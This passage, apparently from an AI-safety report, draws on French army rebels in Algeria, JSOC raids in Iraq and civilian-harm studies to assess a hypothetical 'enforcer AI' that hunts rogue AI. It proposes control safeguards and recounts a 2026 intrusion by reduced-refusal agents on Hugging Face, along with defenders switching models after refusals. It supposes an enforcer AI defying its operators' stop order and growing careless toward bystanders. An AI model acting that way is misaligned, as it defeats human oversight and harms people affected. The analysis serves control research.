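These officers now applied their ideas about control more widely. Trinquier told a newspaper that "we must make the population docile and manageable". Some also wanted a revolution in Algeria itself, with land reform and equal rights for Muslims, which most settlers had long opposed. The government had once supported integrating Algeria into France, but de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959.

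In January 1960 settlers put up barricades in Algiers. Jean Gardes, who headed the army's psychological warfare branch, went to prison for helping them. The penalties did little to deter anyone. The Marxists Internet Archive's chronology records that in March 1961 the court acquitted every defendant who was present.

The next revolt began the following month, on the night of 21 April 1961, when units of the Foreign Legion seized Algiers for a group of retired generals. Maurice Challe led the group, with Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller. According to Country Studies, they meant to take control of Algeria and bring down de Gaulle. In his proclamation, Challe asked soldiers whether they wanted Algiers to become a Soviet base and said he was acting so that the army's dead "will not have died for nothing". Zeller had written in 1957 that the army could no longer obey for the sake of words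 such as "duty" and "discipline". The revolt, known as the generals' putsch, collapsed in four days.

Salan and several colonels then went underground and took over the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), which settler activists had founded a few months earlier. Godard modelled its structure on that of the FLN, whose network he had helped destroy. Under Salan and Godard, it had three main branches:

- **Organising the masses**, led by Gardes
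- **Intelligence and operations**, led by Jean-Claude Pérez, a doctor
- **Psychological action and propaganda**, led by Jean-Jacques Susini, a former student leader

Salan, Godard and Gardes had held senior posts in the campaign against the FLN, while Pérez and Susini were civilians. Argoud and Joseph Broizat, both counterinsurgency officers, also joined the OAS. The group carried out bombings and assassinations in Algeria and France, and killed about 2,000 people, most of them Algerian Muslims. Grau observes that its members used techniques they had previously associated with the FLN.

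The OAS's methods had become very like the FLN's. Its purpose is harder to classify, because the OAS fought to keep Algeria French and the FLN fought to make it independent. Most of the officers seem to have wanted power in order to keep Algeria French, although a few wanted more. General Lionel-Max Chassin, who admired the dictatorships in Spain and Portugal, threatened in May 1958 to lead 15,000 men to Paris.

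The officers had been assigned to keep Algeria French, and they kept trying after their government withdrew the assignment. They failed the test of standing down when told to, which separates forces that share only their enemy's methods from those that also share its purposes. Yet they hadn't adopted their enemy's goal, and most of them weren't seeking power for its own sake. An enforcer AI could therefore turn on its operators just because it cared more about eliminating rogue AI than about obeying them. It might see their order to stop as proof that a rogue AI had deceived them, just as the OAS claimed that de Gaulle was a communist agent.

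### Other causes of the revolt

The revolt depended on the army as well as the settlers, though there is a strong case that the settlers were the main cause. They started the uprising of May 1958 and founded the OAS. Contretemps, introducing the historian Sylvie Thénault's work on settler violence, traces the setting in which the OAS grew to a colonial society long based on segregation and injustice. But settlers alone could not have threatened to land paratroopers near Paris. The army's doctrine also influenced the settlers' role, since its psychological warfare specialists had helped organise them to put pressure on the government.

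Some of the officers had formed their political views before the conflict. Chassin and Paul Cherrière, another general who plotted in 1958, had belonged to a secret anti-communist network in the army in the 1930s. The conflict gave such men an opportunity and a vocabulary, but it can't have created their hostility to parliamentary government, because they already felt it.

Humiliation mattered too. Many officers had lived through the defeat of 1940, Dien Bien Phu and the failed Suez expedition of 1956. Afrique XXI's *The astonishing legacy of French counter-insurgency doctrine* discusses a book by the historian Terrence Peterson that presents the campaign in Algeria as an attempt to erase the disaster in Indochina. Humiliation helps explain why the doctrine spread among officers, because the doctrine attributed their defeats to a lack of the right techniques, but it explains less well who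 rebelled. Trinquier, a veteran of Indochina and one of the doctrine's best-known writers, took no part in the 1961 putsch. Lacheroy and Argoud did, and courts sentenced both to death in their absence. Challe had taken little part in the earlier plots.

Other rebels gave a more personal reason. Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc told his judges that he could not abandon the Muslims who had fought beside him. He had probably seen what the FLN did to Algerians who worked with France. The army had encouraged this sense of obligation for years because it helped win people over, but the same obligation had become a reason to disobey.

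Torture existed before the doctrine. French colonial armies had used brutality to intimidate people since the nineteenth century, and an official inspector, Roger Wuillaume, reported in 1955 that police in Algeria were torturing suspects. The government sent Teitgen to Algiers in 1956 partly to reform that police force. Torture therefore fails the requirement that a trait be absent before the conflict, though the army's use of it grew. Organising residents by block and claiming that soldiers had to educate the nation politically owe much more to what officers thought they had learned from the Viet Minh.

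The British army offers one test of how much the doctrine mattered. British officers also fought colonial rebels in Asia and Africa, and in Kenya they copied the rebels closely, but they never developed a theory that linked those wars to security at home, according to Finch. They also didn't turn on their government. The comparison supports the view that the doctrine helped cause the French revolt, but Britain's wars were smaller, and none took place in territory that was legally part of Britain.

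Brazilian officers studied French doctrine from the late 1950s, partly through French instructors in Argentina, and taught it in their own war college. In 1964 they overthrew their elected president. Brazil had no settlers fighting to keep a colony and had not lost a colonial war, and Chisholm describes the country as facing rural unrest but no immediate armed threat. The doctrine could apparently encourage a coup without any of the circumstances present in Algeria. However, Brazil's army had long claimed a right to intervene in politics, so its officers needed less persuading to stage a coup.

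Brazil also complicates the argument about convergence, because its officers learned the doctrine from other soldiers rather than by fighting insurgents. An enforcer AI might similarly pick up a dangerous view of its opponents from its training material before meeting any of them.

The most plausible account is that the doctrine made rebellion easier to justify, while the settlers and a weak government made it possible. Few officers rebelled because of a theory alone. According to War on the Rocks, Trinquier and David Galula, whose books later became famous, were not central to French strategy. But the doctrine had official backing, and it gave officers who were already angry a reason to treat their government's decision as an enemy victory.

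### Why the putsch failed

On 23 April 1961 de Gaulle appeared on television in his general's uniform and forbade every soldier to obey the rebels. The rebels controlled the radio station in Algiers, but conscripts across Algeria heard the speech on their own transistor radios. Many then refused orders or obstructed officers who supported the putsch. Air force crews flew transport planes to France, which left the rebels with fewer aircraft for an attack on the mainland.

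The conscripts expected to go home within a couple of years to families and jobs, ties that the professional soldiers often lacked. Most conscripts served in fixed garrisons, while the paratroopers and the Foreign Legion did much of the hardest fighting. Many officers in those units had been at war almost continuously since the 1940s. The conscripts and the professionals distrusted each other, partly because many conscripts found torture repugnant.

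Yet conscripts had been passive in May 1958, when their ties to home were much the same. The government was falling apart then, and the rebels were calling for de Gaulle, a national hero. By 1961 de Gaulle was president, and about three quarters of voters had supported his policy of self-determination in a referendum that January. He also gave soldiers a clear order directly, bypassing their officers. The conscripts acted on their outside loyalties and stopped the putsch only once someone they regarded as legitimate told them what to do.

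An enforcer made of copies of one AI model would have no equivalent of the conscripts. If one copy decided that an order to stop was illegitimate, the others would probably agree. The enforcer's operators could create a substitute by leaving computing power and network access under the control of people and separately built systems that don't answer to it. The order to stop would also have to reach those people and systems through a channel the enforcer couldn't block.

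## Special operations raids in Iraq and the question of civilian harm

American special operations troops in Iraq also set out to organise themselves more like their enemy. But unlike the French officers who revolted over Algeria, they left when their government told them to. The torture in Algiers left open whether a force that tolerates more harm to bystanders is more likely to win. Research on Iraq, Chechnya and Vietnam addresses that question.

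### Networks against networks

In the early 1990s David Ronfeldt and John Arquilla, two analysts who worked with RAND, coined the term "netwar" for conflicts in which small, scattered groups coordinate, often without a central command. In *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future* (2001), they argued that hierarchies, including most governments, struggle to fight such groups. A group with many centres can lose several and carry on, while one that depends on a central figure may not survive his capture.

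They concluded that it takes networks to fight networks. Arquilla repeated the point in *It Takes a Network* (Los Angeles Times, 2002), comparing it to the need for tanks to fight tanks. He worried that the planned Department of Homeland Security, another hierarchy, would slow the country down.

Ronfeldt and Arquilla wanted governments to learn the same principles of organisation as their adversaries without "mirroring the adversary", although the tank comparison sounds like advice to copy the enemy. They also wanted governments to keep enough central authority to make the different parts cooperate, which would produce a mixture of network and hierarchy.

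They thought that new communications technology favoured networks of every kind, good and bad. Criminals and terrorists often adopted networks first because established institutions held them back less, and governments might follow only after a serious defeat. On this account, technology pushes both sides towards networks, and conflict mainly makes the slower side change faster.

### How the raids sped up

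General Stanley McChrystal took command of a special operations task force in Iraq in October 2003. Its troops had trained for rare, short missions such as hostage rescues. His 2011 Foreign Policy article, *It Takes a Network*, describes an early visit to the task force's team in Mosul, where about 15 men and a single intelligence analyst worked out of a trailer. The antennas on the roof sent classified information too slowly to be of much use. On the flight back, McChrystal drew an hourglass, with the team at one end, his headquarters at the other and a narrow neck between them.

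Their main opponent was al-Qaeda in Iraq, led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. McChrystal's staff first drew it on whiteboards as an army, with Zarqawi at the top and ranks below. The drawing didn't match what they saw. Local leaders acted without waiting for orders, and fighters in distant cities changed tactics at almost the same time.

The task force responded by bringing analysts from several agencies into one tent and sending drone video to everyone involved in a raid. It also let the commander closest to the action decide whether to launch one, as Hartung explains in *Management by McChrystal*. It organised its work as a repeating cycle:

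1. **Find:** analysts identify a person to pursue.
2. **Fix:** drone operators establish where he is.
3. **Finish:** a combat team captures or kills him.
4. **Exploit:** specialists examine his phone, papers and computer, and interrogators question any prisoners.
5. **Analyse:** analysts use the results to choose the next target.

The task force had always been good at the first three steps. But Liam Collins, a retired colonel writing for the Modern War Institute, reports that captured electronics had often sat unexamined in storage rooms while combat teams waited days for a new target. Under the new system, analysts began examining captured material while soldiers were still clearing the building. The task force sometimes completed the whole cycle three times in one night.

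The table combines figures from Collins and from Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*.

| | Early in McChrystal's command | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Raids in a month | 18 (August 2004) | 300 (August 2006) |
| Surveillance aircraft | One Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera | Dozens |
| Interrogation staff | About 12 | More than 100 |
| Length of one cycle | Days or weeks | Hours or minutes |

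It is harder to say how much the raids achieved. Shultz relies heavily on interviews with the task force's commanders, who believed they had broken al-Qaeda in Iraq by 2009. Violent incidents across the country kept rising for about a year after the raids reached 300 a month. After 30,000 more American troops arrived and many Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda, a change known as the Awakening, incidents fell from nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 to fewer than 200 by the end of 2009. McChrystal told Shultz that his teams had sensed the enemy cracking by late 2006, before the number of incidents began to fall.

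The raids also changed the people they targeted. Collins writes that many al-Qaeda fighters began sleeping in suicide vests to avoid capture. McChrystal wanted to remove local leaders so quickly that their replacements would be younger and less experienced. Hartung cites a study of US military data which found that killing leaders led to more attacks, because their successors were more aggressive. The successors could have been both less experienced and more aggressive, since an inexperienced leader may have more to prove.

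### Wrong targets and Camp Nama

A faster cycle produces more mistakes even if its error rate stays the same. The task force belonged to the Joint Special Operations Command. In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, *Top Secret America* (2011), by Dana Priest and William Arkin, reports that two senior commanders said the command's raids hit the right home, business or person only about half the time, which they considered a good rate. That figure covers the command's raids in general, but if it held in Iraq, wrong targets would have risen from about 9 in August 2004 to about 150 in August 2006.

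The task force also widened its range of targets. It first pursued the leaders of Saddam Hussein's fallen government and later pursued al-Qaeda's middle managers, who were far more numerous. McChrystal told Shultz that trying to pick out one key person at a time was "a fool's mission". The PBS programme Frontline later found a similar shift toward mid-level fighters in Afghanistan. An auditor who tracked only an enforcer AI's error rate would miss both a growing number of errors and a looser definition of a target.

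The cycle could also reinforce its own mistakes. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) drew on his service with a special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. He concluded that its targeting process strengthened a narrow view of the province instead of clarifying its politics. Suppose soldiers raid the wrong shop and take the owner's phone. It will contain the numbers of his cousins and customers, and analysts looking for a network will treat those contacts as one.

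The best-known abuse of prisoners took place at Camp Nama, a secret headquarters at Baghdad's airport used by a unit then called Task Force 6-26. Deseret News describes a windowless "Black Room" where soldiers beat prisoners with rifle butts to find out where Zarqawi was. Elsewhere in the camp, they used prisoners for paintball target practice. Placards read "No blood, no foul". In Human Rights Watch's *No Blood, No Foul*, soldiers described abuse in Iraq as authorised and routine, even after the Abu Ghraib prison scandal of 2004. According to China Daily (2006), critics told the New York Times that the Camp Nama interrogations had produced little useful information.

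Reports of abuse go back to 2003, before the raids sped up, so the abuse doesn't show that faster raids made the task force crueller. Collins says McChrystal later built a professional interrogation centre with proper oversight, and that this helped make the cycle faster. If so, the task force became more restrained as it sped up. But Human Rights Watch was still receiving reports of mistreatment in 2006, so the new centre may not have ended it. Going by Priest and Arkin's figures, the wider command held about 1,000 prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan in jails that it alone controlled, so few outsiders could check for mistreatment.

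### Did the task force copy its enemy?

McChrystal's account favours copying the enemy. He wrote that to defeat a network "we had to become a network ourselves", and that his command and its enemy increasingly shared features such as decentralised decisions and a preference for competence over rank. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) gives his article a blunter title, "Becoming the Enemy". Spencer Ackerman of Wired went further, in a passage included in Frontline's *How JSOC Became a Force of “Networked Ninjas”* (2011), and called the command "essentially the U.S.' very own al-Qaida".

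But the task force could not have copied its drone fleet from al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had none. Small Wars Journal quotes McChrystal as saying "we had one Predator available to us, and we built an entire fleet". The task force also bought satellite capacity to send captured files to Washington, where specialists could examine them within hours.

The command's later operations in Yemen and Somalia show how much the method depended on equipment. Maass, in *Firing Blind*, describes a military study of its surveillance there. In Iraq, more than 80% of the operations to capture or kill a target took place within 150 kilometres of an air base. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the base in Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Drones could spend half their flight time getting there and back, and the command never had as many as it needed. By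 then it had years of practice at working as a network, but this couldn't make up for the shortage of aircraft.

Technology alone doesn't explain the change either. Other American security agencies could buy much of the same equipment, yet Priest and Arkin found that most remained large, secretive and hierarchical. Comparing the task force with these agencies is roughly like comparing an enforcer with similar AI systems that don't hunt rogue AI, as suggested earlier. Most likely, technology made the new form of organisation possible and the fight gave the task force a reason to adopt it. A determined commander also helped, and we can't separate his influence from that of the conflict by studying only one unit.

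The resemblance also had limits. By 2007 the task force held a daily video meeting that connected thousands of people in as many as 72 places, which a clandestine group could not have risked. McChrystal's superiors could still give him orders, and he could still set his teams' priorities. This was close to the mix of network and hierarchy that Ronfeldt and Arquilla had recommended.

The task force's purpose doesn't seem to have changed. As targets became scarce in 2009, it cut back to two or three raids a night and began handing missions to Iraqi troops, and in 2011 it left its base at Balad. An enforcer should withdraw like this when its work is finished, but withdrawing was easier than it looks because the same command had plenty of work in Afghanistan.

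### When harm to civilians backfires

Conflict would push an enforcer to tolerate more collateral damage only if tolerating it helped the enforcer win. This is hard to test in a real war because armies use the most force where insurgents are already strong. A village that loses many civilians may therefore see many attacks afterwards even if the deaths did not cause them.

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, used records of where and when violence took place in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to examine what happened after each side killed civilians. Insurgents carried out more attacks after coalition forces killed civilians, and fewer after insurgents did. This drop did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. In a 2010 version of the study, the effects lasted less than four weeks.

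Their explanation is that civilians have information both sides need. A shopkeeper who sees men burying a bomb can call the nearest base, but he may not if soldiers have just killed his neighbour. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, tested this with declassified records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them.

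In Chechnya, harm to civilians seemed to have the opposite effect. Lyall (2009) studied Russian artillery fire on villages between 2000 and 2005 in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* Siroky and Dzutsati explain that Russian doctrine called for barrages on random days and at random intervals, without any sign of enemy movement. In a passage that Good Authority quotes, Lyall also attributed 29% of the shelling from the main Russian base to drunken soldiers. This made the shelling useful for research, because it meant that the Russians weren't simply targeting the most rebellious places.

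Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians hadn't shelled, and compared insurgent attacks before and after. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling didn't provoke more attacks either.

Research on Vietnam supports the view that harming civilians backfires. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) tracked control of individual hamlets over time, which the US military had rated on a five-point scale (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). Bombers targeted hamlets that already leaned toward the communist Viet Cong, so the study used several methods to account for this, including matching bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. All the methods showed that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong. According to Newswise's summary, this happened because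 neutral civilians moved to the Viet Cong's side.

Dell and Querubin reached a similar result by comparing hamlets that were nearly identical but were bombed different amounts. An algorithm that helped choose targets for air strikes rounded each hamlet's security score to a whole grade, so if the cutoff was 2.5, hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 would receive different grades. More bombing led to more insurgent activity and weaker local government. They also compared neighbouring regions and found that the US Army's reliance on firepower probably produced more attacks than the Marines' efforts to win people over.

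### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. Insurgents who firmly control a village have less reason to attack there, so attacks can fall because the government has lost control. Fighters might also leave a shelled village and attack somewhere else. But Condra and Shapiro counted attacks too, and their results differ from Lyall's, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

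The armies may also have depended on civilians to different degrees. Coalition troops in Iraq relied on tips and were trying to build support for a new government, so they had more to lose when civilians stopped helping than an army that expected no help from villagers.

Zhukov (2023) proposes another explanation, based on data from Chechnya and many other conflicts. Low or moderate government violence increases resistance because it angers more people than it stops. Beyond some threshold, the rebels can no longer recruit and the rebellion collapses, even though the government is killing more innocent people. Most governments can't or won't go that far. Chechnya might have been above the threshold and Iraq below it, but the bombing of Vietnam was enormous and still backfired. The threshold must therefore vary widely, as Zhukov acknowledges, and a commander couldn't know beforehand where it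 was.

A threshold would make experience a less reliable restraint on an enforcer. Operators who saw moderate harm backfire might decide to use less force, or they might decide that they hadn't used enough. A Lawfare review criticizes *Small Wars, Big Data*, which Shapiro co-wrote, for saying too little about "brute force" methods such as mass imprisonment, resettlement and killing. Arreguín-Toft believed that such methods fail when a country wants lasting political control, but a government that only wants to destroy its enemy might not care about that.

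### The return to restraint

American doctrine moved toward restraint while the raids in Iraq were speeding up. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24, which, according to War on the Rocks, focused the Army on protecting the population. The Marines were already working this way in Anbar province, where they set up small outposts, allied with tribal leaders and recruited local police. Weekly attacks there fell from 450 in early January 2007 to about 150 four months later.

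The manual does not fully explain the fall in violence. War on the Rocks also lists extra troops, large cash payments, concrete barriers, armoured vehicles and better targeting, and says that neither soldiers nor academics agree on the cause. A study that Shultz quotes emphasises the Awakening, in which tribesmen changed sides. It estimates that without them, violence at the end of the troop increase would still have been at its mid-2006 level. The tribesmen eventually numbered more than 90,000, but fewer than 10,000 received the government jobs they had expected. The successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq then recruited among those the government dismissed. It later became the Islamic State and captured Mosul in 2014.

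When McChrystal became the commander in Afghanistan in 2009, he made reducing civilian casualties a major priority and tightened limits on air strikes and other heavy weapons. One reason officials gave, according to Shaver and Shapiro (2017), was that civilian deaths would make Afghans less willing to cooperate. McChrystal also expanded the network he had built in Iraq. He could therefore pursue speed and reduce collateral damage at the same time, though neither automatically led to the other.

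Many soldiers objected that the limits kept them from calling in air strikes or artillery when under fire, and that insurgents who knew the limits could exploit them. Shapiro argued in 2010 that the choice between protecting civilians and protecting troops was a false one. He estimated that in Helmand province, avoiding ten typical incidents of civilian harm would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty, RFE/RL reported.

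These figures support restraint, but they don't fully answer the soldiers' objection. If a rule prevented ten such incidents but caused two casualties among troops who had to hold their fire, the troops would suffer one more casualty overall, though many Afghans would be better off. A commander who counted only American casualties would drop the rule. Christopher Kolenda, who drafted McChrystal's counterinsurgency guidance, later treated civilian harm as a strategic problem in *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda and Reid, 2016). That argument gives commanders more kinds of losses to consider, but it still depends on how much civilian harm sets back their own side.

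Afghanistan suggests that restraint lasts when a force needs the cooperation of the people it might harm. In a later case, the force didn't need tips from the people it attacked or from their neighbours. In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. The first attack left survivors in the water. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second missile, which killed them. The Intercept (2026) reports that they had been waving, but that Bradley didn't regard this as a surrender with both arms. Under the Pentagon's own manual, it is dishonourable to attack people whom shipwreck has left helpless. The case is only weak evidence that restraint depends on needing cooperation, because the government and its view of what the law allowed had also changed.

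The need for people's cooperation seems to protect them best when they can also refuse to give it and violence can't obtain the same thing. The interrogators at Camp Nama badly wanted information from their prisoners, but they thought they could force it out of them.

### Would an enforcer AI need anyone's help?

An enforcer would have reason to stay on good terms with the owners of infected machines, who can report strange behaviour, hand over logs, provide passwords and install patches. If an enforcer wrongly wipes a clinic's server and the clinic loses its patient records, it may not report the next infection, and neighbouring clinics may hear about it.

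This protection weakens as the enforcer gets better at working alone. In an invented example, a careless sweep catches five more rogue copies than a careful one but angers 20 owners who would otherwise have reported six other copies. The enforcer therefore catches one fewer copy overall by being careless. If better sensors let it find four of those six without any reports, it loses only two and catches three more overall by being careless, even though the owners suffer as much as before.

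Some owners couldn't help anyway. Nobody is watching a forgotten camera in an empty warehouse, and a small foreign company may not know how to contact the enforcer's operators. Internet providers and foreign governments could still withhold cooperation for these owners' sake, as long as the enforcer couldn't bypass them.

In Iraq, the effects of civilian deaths appeared over the following weeks. If an enforcer completes a hunt in seconds and its developer scores it every night, it would get credit for removing rogue copies long before anyone noticed that owners had stopped calling. The developer could delay part of the score until those effects were visible.

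Operators could also keep the enforcer dependent on other people's cooperation. They could build it so that it can't enter a machine without a key held by the owner or the internet provider, who could withdraw the key after a harmful mistake. Some rogue copies would escape while the enforcer waited for permission. Its operators would have to accept those escapes in advance, because when the hunt was going badly they would be tempted to remove the key requirement along with other restraints.

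## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the limits on defenders' AI

In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was tracing an intrusion by AI agents when the first models it tried refused to help. The team found another model that would. This gave the defenders access to dangerous material, a much smaller step toward resembling a rogue AI than permission to break into other people's machines.

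The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing them on hacking tasks with their refusals reduced. METR and Redwood Research found in their review that about 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### Tracing 17,000 events

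The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with raising the alarm by connecting several signals.

Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion sooner. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security executives, explains for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, that the early probes were individually too minor to trigger an investigation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several monitoring tools produced warnings, but nobody put them together during the attack. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on a Saturday, the busiest day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

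To work out what the intruders had done, the team then gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from false trails. Ten people spending one minute on each event would have needed about three and a half working days. Hugging Face says the agents took hours, which let it "match the adversary's speed".

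This speed would be a sign of convergence only if humans had approved fewer of the consequential actions. Hugging Face describes its agents mainly as analysts, but OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the intrusion, so the agents may have done more than analysis.

Most of the repair relied on Hugging Face's control over its own systems. It cut off network access, closed the flaws that had let the intruders in and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Lee, because the intruders had left behind test code that looked just like malicious software. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI called on 20 July to ask for help revoking stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them. The defenders didn't have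 to hunt down 700 agents, because rebuilding a machine removed anything the agents had put there.

The agents worked from a computer outside the company that they had hijacked. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of a "counter-intervention" in which it recovered some of the agents' logs from that computer. The quoted passage doesn't explain how Hugging Face got the logs or whether the computer's owner agreed. If the owner or the hosting company helped, this was ordinary cooperation. Otherwise, the defenders entered a stranger's machine as their attackers had, although they took only evidence.

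### What the refusals blocked

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by AI companies. According to noze, these were Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the companies' safety filters blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without Z.ai's involvement. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the passwords in the log inside the company.

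This is a mild, real example of the conflict between control and effectiveness that Vermeer feared. It is hard to tell how much the refusals mattered, because Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost or report that the delay let the intruders get any further.

The refusals limited the material defenders could use AI to analyze, whereas restraints on an enforcer limit the actions it can take. GLM-5.2 gave the team access to dangerous material without giving any AI system more freedom to act. A model that reads logs on its owner's computers doesn't seize anything or put bystanders at risk.

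The two are not entirely separate, because a model that can explain an attack can often help write one. Running a model privately also removes an outside check, since no AI company can monitor its use or cut off access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised open models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Such freedom is convenient for a team reading its own logs, but it would be a warning sign in an enforcer that enters other people's machines.

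### Calls for looser limits

Security professionals were complaining about limits on AI before the intrusion. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

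Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. The dispute was largely about Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which are working demonstrations of a security flaw. Defenders use them to understand and fix flaws, and attackers can use them to break in. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that any fix to the model would make it less useful to defenders.

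Researchers also warned that Chinese developers and government-backed hackers wouldn't give up similar tools. This kind of argument could drive convergence, because it treats the opponent's freedom as a reason to loosen one's own limits. But the letter's signers wanted access to models that Anthropic had released with safeguards, and they didn't ask the company to remove those safeguards.

After Hugging Face described the refusals, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue". Delangue argued that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. His company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, so it benefits when defenders look for alternatives to hosted ones.

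But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It sent its complaints to the companies involved and advised other defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an emergency.

Sacks had a point that blocking a task does little good if a free model does it equally well. But GLM-5.2's success at reading logs doesn't show that it could match the best American models at finding new flaws. The intrusion is also a strong reason not to loosen limits for everyone, since American models with reduced refusals carried it out.

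### Permissive models for verified defenders

AI companies had already begun giving some users more permissive models. OpenAI reasoned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find flaws in a program could come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to attack it. Knowing who is asking helps to tell them apart. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

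| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Withholds Mythos Preview from general release and offers it to selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users |
| Mid-April | Anthropic | Starts its Cyber Verification Program |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
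| June | OpenAI | Makes GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Creates two access tiers and introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Puts Mythos 5 inside security tools |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Divides its programme into three tiers |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers |

Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and AppSec Santa (2026) dates the start of its verification programme to the middle of that month. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) covered the June change, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had often met refusals before the August one. The loosening was already well under way by July, so the Hugging Face intrusion may have sped it up but can't have started it.

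The early programmes expanded access more than freedom to act. Under OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified defenders got fewer refusals when analysing malware or checking whether a fix worked. The safeguards still blocked password theft, stealth and attacks on third parties' systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing.

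The August tiers separate the two kinds of loosening more clearly. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse. Daybreak Red offers a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack.

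| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Filters seem to have been Hugging Face's main problem in its investigation, and Blue is meant for that kind of work. Removing the filters barely changed how often the model would help build an advanced attack. A company can therefore let defenders study an intrusion without giving them a model that readily helps with attacks.

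Daybreak users must verify their identity, accept monitoring and promise to use the models only for approved work. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a device that confirms who is logging in. OpenAI encourages customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and to specify which systems the agent may access.

Anthropic gave defenders some of a powerful model's benefits without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user of a partner's security tool might receive a suggested repair from Mythos 5 but couldn't ask it to write an attack. In Anthropic's own tool, a person has to approve every repair.

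Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had these tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response and analysing malicious software. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- **Red Team Access** lets up to 75 people in an organisation use Claude to attack systems that they have permission to test.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government.

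In-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Every tier bans mass destruction of data or devices, which would prohibit another attack like BrickerBot. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model.

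Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days, but Hugging Face's agents finished their analysis in hours. A team that applied for verification only after an intrusion might not be approved until it no longer needed access.

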